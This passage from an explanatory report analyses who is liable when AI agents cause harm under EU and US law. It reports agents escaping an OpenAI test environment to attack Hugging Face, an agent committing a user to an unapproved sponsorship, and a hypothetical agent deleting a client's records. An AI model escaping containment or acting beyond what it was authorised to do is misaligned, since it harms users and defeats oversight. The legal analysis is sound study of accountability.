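They also object to the requirement that high-risk systems be accurate. When an agent allocates limited housing assistance, balancing efficiency against fairness and local priorities, there may be no single correct answer to measure it against. They are right about such decisions, but a lot of agent work is easier to check. Whether an agent stopped the wrong machine or emailed the wrong person is a matter of fact, so a regulator could set a standard for it.

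The analysis concentrates on high-risk agents that run on the most capable models, where the Act's protections are greatest. Most of the agents in the incidents described earlier would not qualify as high-risk, so the Act would do even less about them. For those agents, it covers the model but, apart from transparency rules and a few outright bans, places few requirements on what someone builds around it.

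### Product liability in Europe

A fine under the AI Act goes to a public budget, not to the person harmed. That person may have a claim under the EU's product liability rules, which date from 1985. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that the EU updated them in 2024. The revised law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Each EU country has to pass its own version, and Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament.

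The liability is strict, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Software now counts as a product, so a business that sells an app, a plugin or an AI tool is liable on the same terms as a manufacturer of physical goods. Januschewsky adds that a manufacturer that still controls its software can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update.

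The directive compensates individuals only for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to private property, and for the loss or corruption of data that they didn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive wouldn't change that. It also wouldn't have compensated Scott Shambaugh for the damage to his reputation.

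Several parties can be liable for the same defect, and none of them can exclude that liability in its terms of service. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component if the manufacturer built that component in or agreed to its inclusion. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then sells it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. A firm that added its own skills to OpenClaw, loosened its permissions and sold the result could become a manufacturer in this way.

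Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. But if a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that component, even though the volunteer who wrote it isn't. OpenClaw is a harder case because the software is free but has corporate sponsors and a business version in preparation. A court would have to decide how much of this is commercial.

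The directive's text also leaves unclear whether a skill written entirely in English is a product. The directive treats software as a product but not information, such as the text of an e-book. SKILL.md reads like a page of advice, but it works much like a program when an agent uses it. A program seems the better comparison when an agent has carried out the instructions and caused damage.

#### Is a model reached over the internet a component?

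Most agents call a model on a company's servers rather than containing it. According to the directive's introduction, software is a product however people get it, including through the cloud. The directive's definition of a component also includes digital services connected to a product, if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without them. An agent can't do anything useful without its model, so the model seems to qualify as a component.

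The difficulty is that the manufacturer must have built the component in or agreed to it. HubSpot easily meets this condition because it chose OpenAI's models for Breeze. OpenClaw lets each operator choose a model, and according to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand. GPT could therefore be a component in a Breeze agent but not in an OpenClaw one.

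That wouldn't necessarily clear OpenAI. A claimant could argue that the model is itself a product and was defective. OpenAI might reply that the fault was in the design of the agent built around the model, which is a recognised defence for component makers. No court can have decided these points yet, because the new rules don't apply until 9 December.

The European Commission withdrew a proposed EU law meant to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI. Until something replaces the proposal, claims based on carelessness depend on each country's own law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI product. A revival is uncertain, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported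 in October that EU lawmakers were split over reviving it.

### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a victim would mostly rely on state law. To win a negligence claim, they have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that failing to meet it caused a foreseeable harm. Product liability claims focus instead on a defect in the product, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, though that was an early ruling on one app.

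Foreseeability is the main obstacle in agent cases, because neither the developer nor the user can predict the particular mistake an agent will make. Courts could define the harm more broadly, since everyone knows that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this would establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but adds that it wouldn't show how to divide the fault.

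#### Two California laws

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover a model provider, a harness developer and an operator, and perhaps the author of a skill. Each of them can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they didn't cause it, or that someone else was more at fault.

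SB 53, also from California, applies to the companies that train the most powerful models. They have to report critical safety incidents, and the largest must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law gives people harmed by an ordinary agent no right to compensation.

#### A proposed framework for agents

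Yao proposes dividing fault according to how the user and the agent worked together. When a person controls each step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. When a person sets the aim and the agent works out the means, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors, which considers who controlled the work. When the AI gives advice and a person acts on it, the closest comparisons are professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where the agent changes its own subgoals without checking with anyone.

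To address drift, Yao borrows the rule about employees who leave their work to pursue their own purposes. An employer is usually not liable for what happens on such a "frolic", but can be liable for what happens on a small detour. Yao combines this rule with strict product liability, which would direct attention to the company that built the agent.

A case from March 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay that, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but had never seen or approved the sponsorship. For Yao, the important question is whether paying for a sponsorship was ever part of a plan that Heyneman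 and the agent shared, and the main evidence is the log of their interaction.

Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer would have to build agents that verify the limits they work under, disclose what they don't know, confirm important steps and keep logs that investigators can use. These practical requirements would have stopped the agent before it committed Heyneman's money. The standard is harder to apply to an assembled agent, because Yao mainly divides fault between a user and a developer. An OpenClaw agent has several developers, and it may have departed from the user's plan because of a skill written by a stranger.

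#### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's testing environment and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the nonprofit's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit relies on California's computer crime law and cites AB 316 to block the argument that the agents acted alone. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

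California sued OpenAI on 16 November, as Katz (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations.

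The cases could show how courts apply AB 316 and how broadly they define foreseeable harm. They are unlikely to settle how to divide responsibility for an assembled agent, because OpenAI both trained the models and ran the tests, so there is no separate operator to blame. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which also sells models to people who build agents, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

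### A free skill deletes a client's records

Suppose the operator of the server agent also stores order records for a client, a small furniture shop. She installs a free skill that deletes duplicate files. Its author has made an honest mistake, and one line instructs the agent to treat any two files with the same name as duplicates. Her OpenClaw agent, running on a GPT model she pays for, permanently deletes a year of the shop's records. The shop spends $8,000 reconstructing them.

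| Law | Whom the shop could sue | What it must prove | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, for compensation | Nothing, since only authorities enforce it | Storing files isn't a high-risk use |
| EU product liability | Nobody | A defect, covered damage and a causal link | The shop lost business data |
| Contract | The operator | She broke a promise, and this caused the loss | Depends on what she promised |
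| Negligence | The operator, perhaps the skill's author or OpenAI | A duty, carelessness, causation and loss | Foreseeability, and limits on purely financial claims |
| US product liability | Perhaps OpenAI | A defect that caused the loss | Whether a model is a product, and whether it was defective |

The operator is the easiest party to hold liable in both Europe and the United States. If she promised to keep the records safe, the shop may not need to prove that she was careless. If it does need to, it can show that she kept no backup, let the agent run shell commands without approval, and installed a stranger's instructions without reading them. She could answer that the registry had given the skill a "Pass" label. That defense might have persuaded a court in January 2026, but it is less convincing after a year of published warnings about skills.

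The skill's author never agreed to anything with the shop, so a disclaimer in the skill's licence may not bind the shop. But a court may doubt that someone who gives away a text file owes a duty of care to every business the file might affect. Many US states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and courts may disagree about whether deleted records count as damaged property. The author may also be anonymous or have no money.

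A claim against OpenAI would have to identify something wrong with the model. The shop could argue that a reasonably safe model asks for confirmation before permanently deleting a year of records. OpenAI would answer that the model followed a skill its customer, the operator, had chosen to install, in a harness where she could have required approval. In California, AB 316 would bar both OpenAI and the operator from arguing in their defense that the agent had acted on its own. Each could still argue that the other was more at fault, and if OpenAI had to pay, its contract with the operator might let it recover the money from her.

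The result in Europe would change if the lost records were private, such as a family's photographs, because the new directive covers that loss. The skill's author would be exempt as a volunteer, and OpenClaw's developers might be too, in which case the family's claim would be against OpenAI. The family might also argue that the operator became a manufacturer by modifying the agent and putting it into service in her business, though installing one skill may not be a substantial enough change.

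The family would have a much simpler claim if the operator had bought a finished agent from a company that included the same free skill. The company would be liable for the skill's defect even without proof that it was careless, although the skill's author would still owe nothing. Whether a family's claim is clear or doubtful can therefore depend on who added the skill to the agent.

Whoever sues will need the agent's transcript to show that the skill, rather than an instruction from the operator, caused the deletion. The transcript is on the operator's machine, and US courts can order her to hand it over. Under the new European rules, a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the defendant refuses, but neither power helps if the agent also deleted the transcript.
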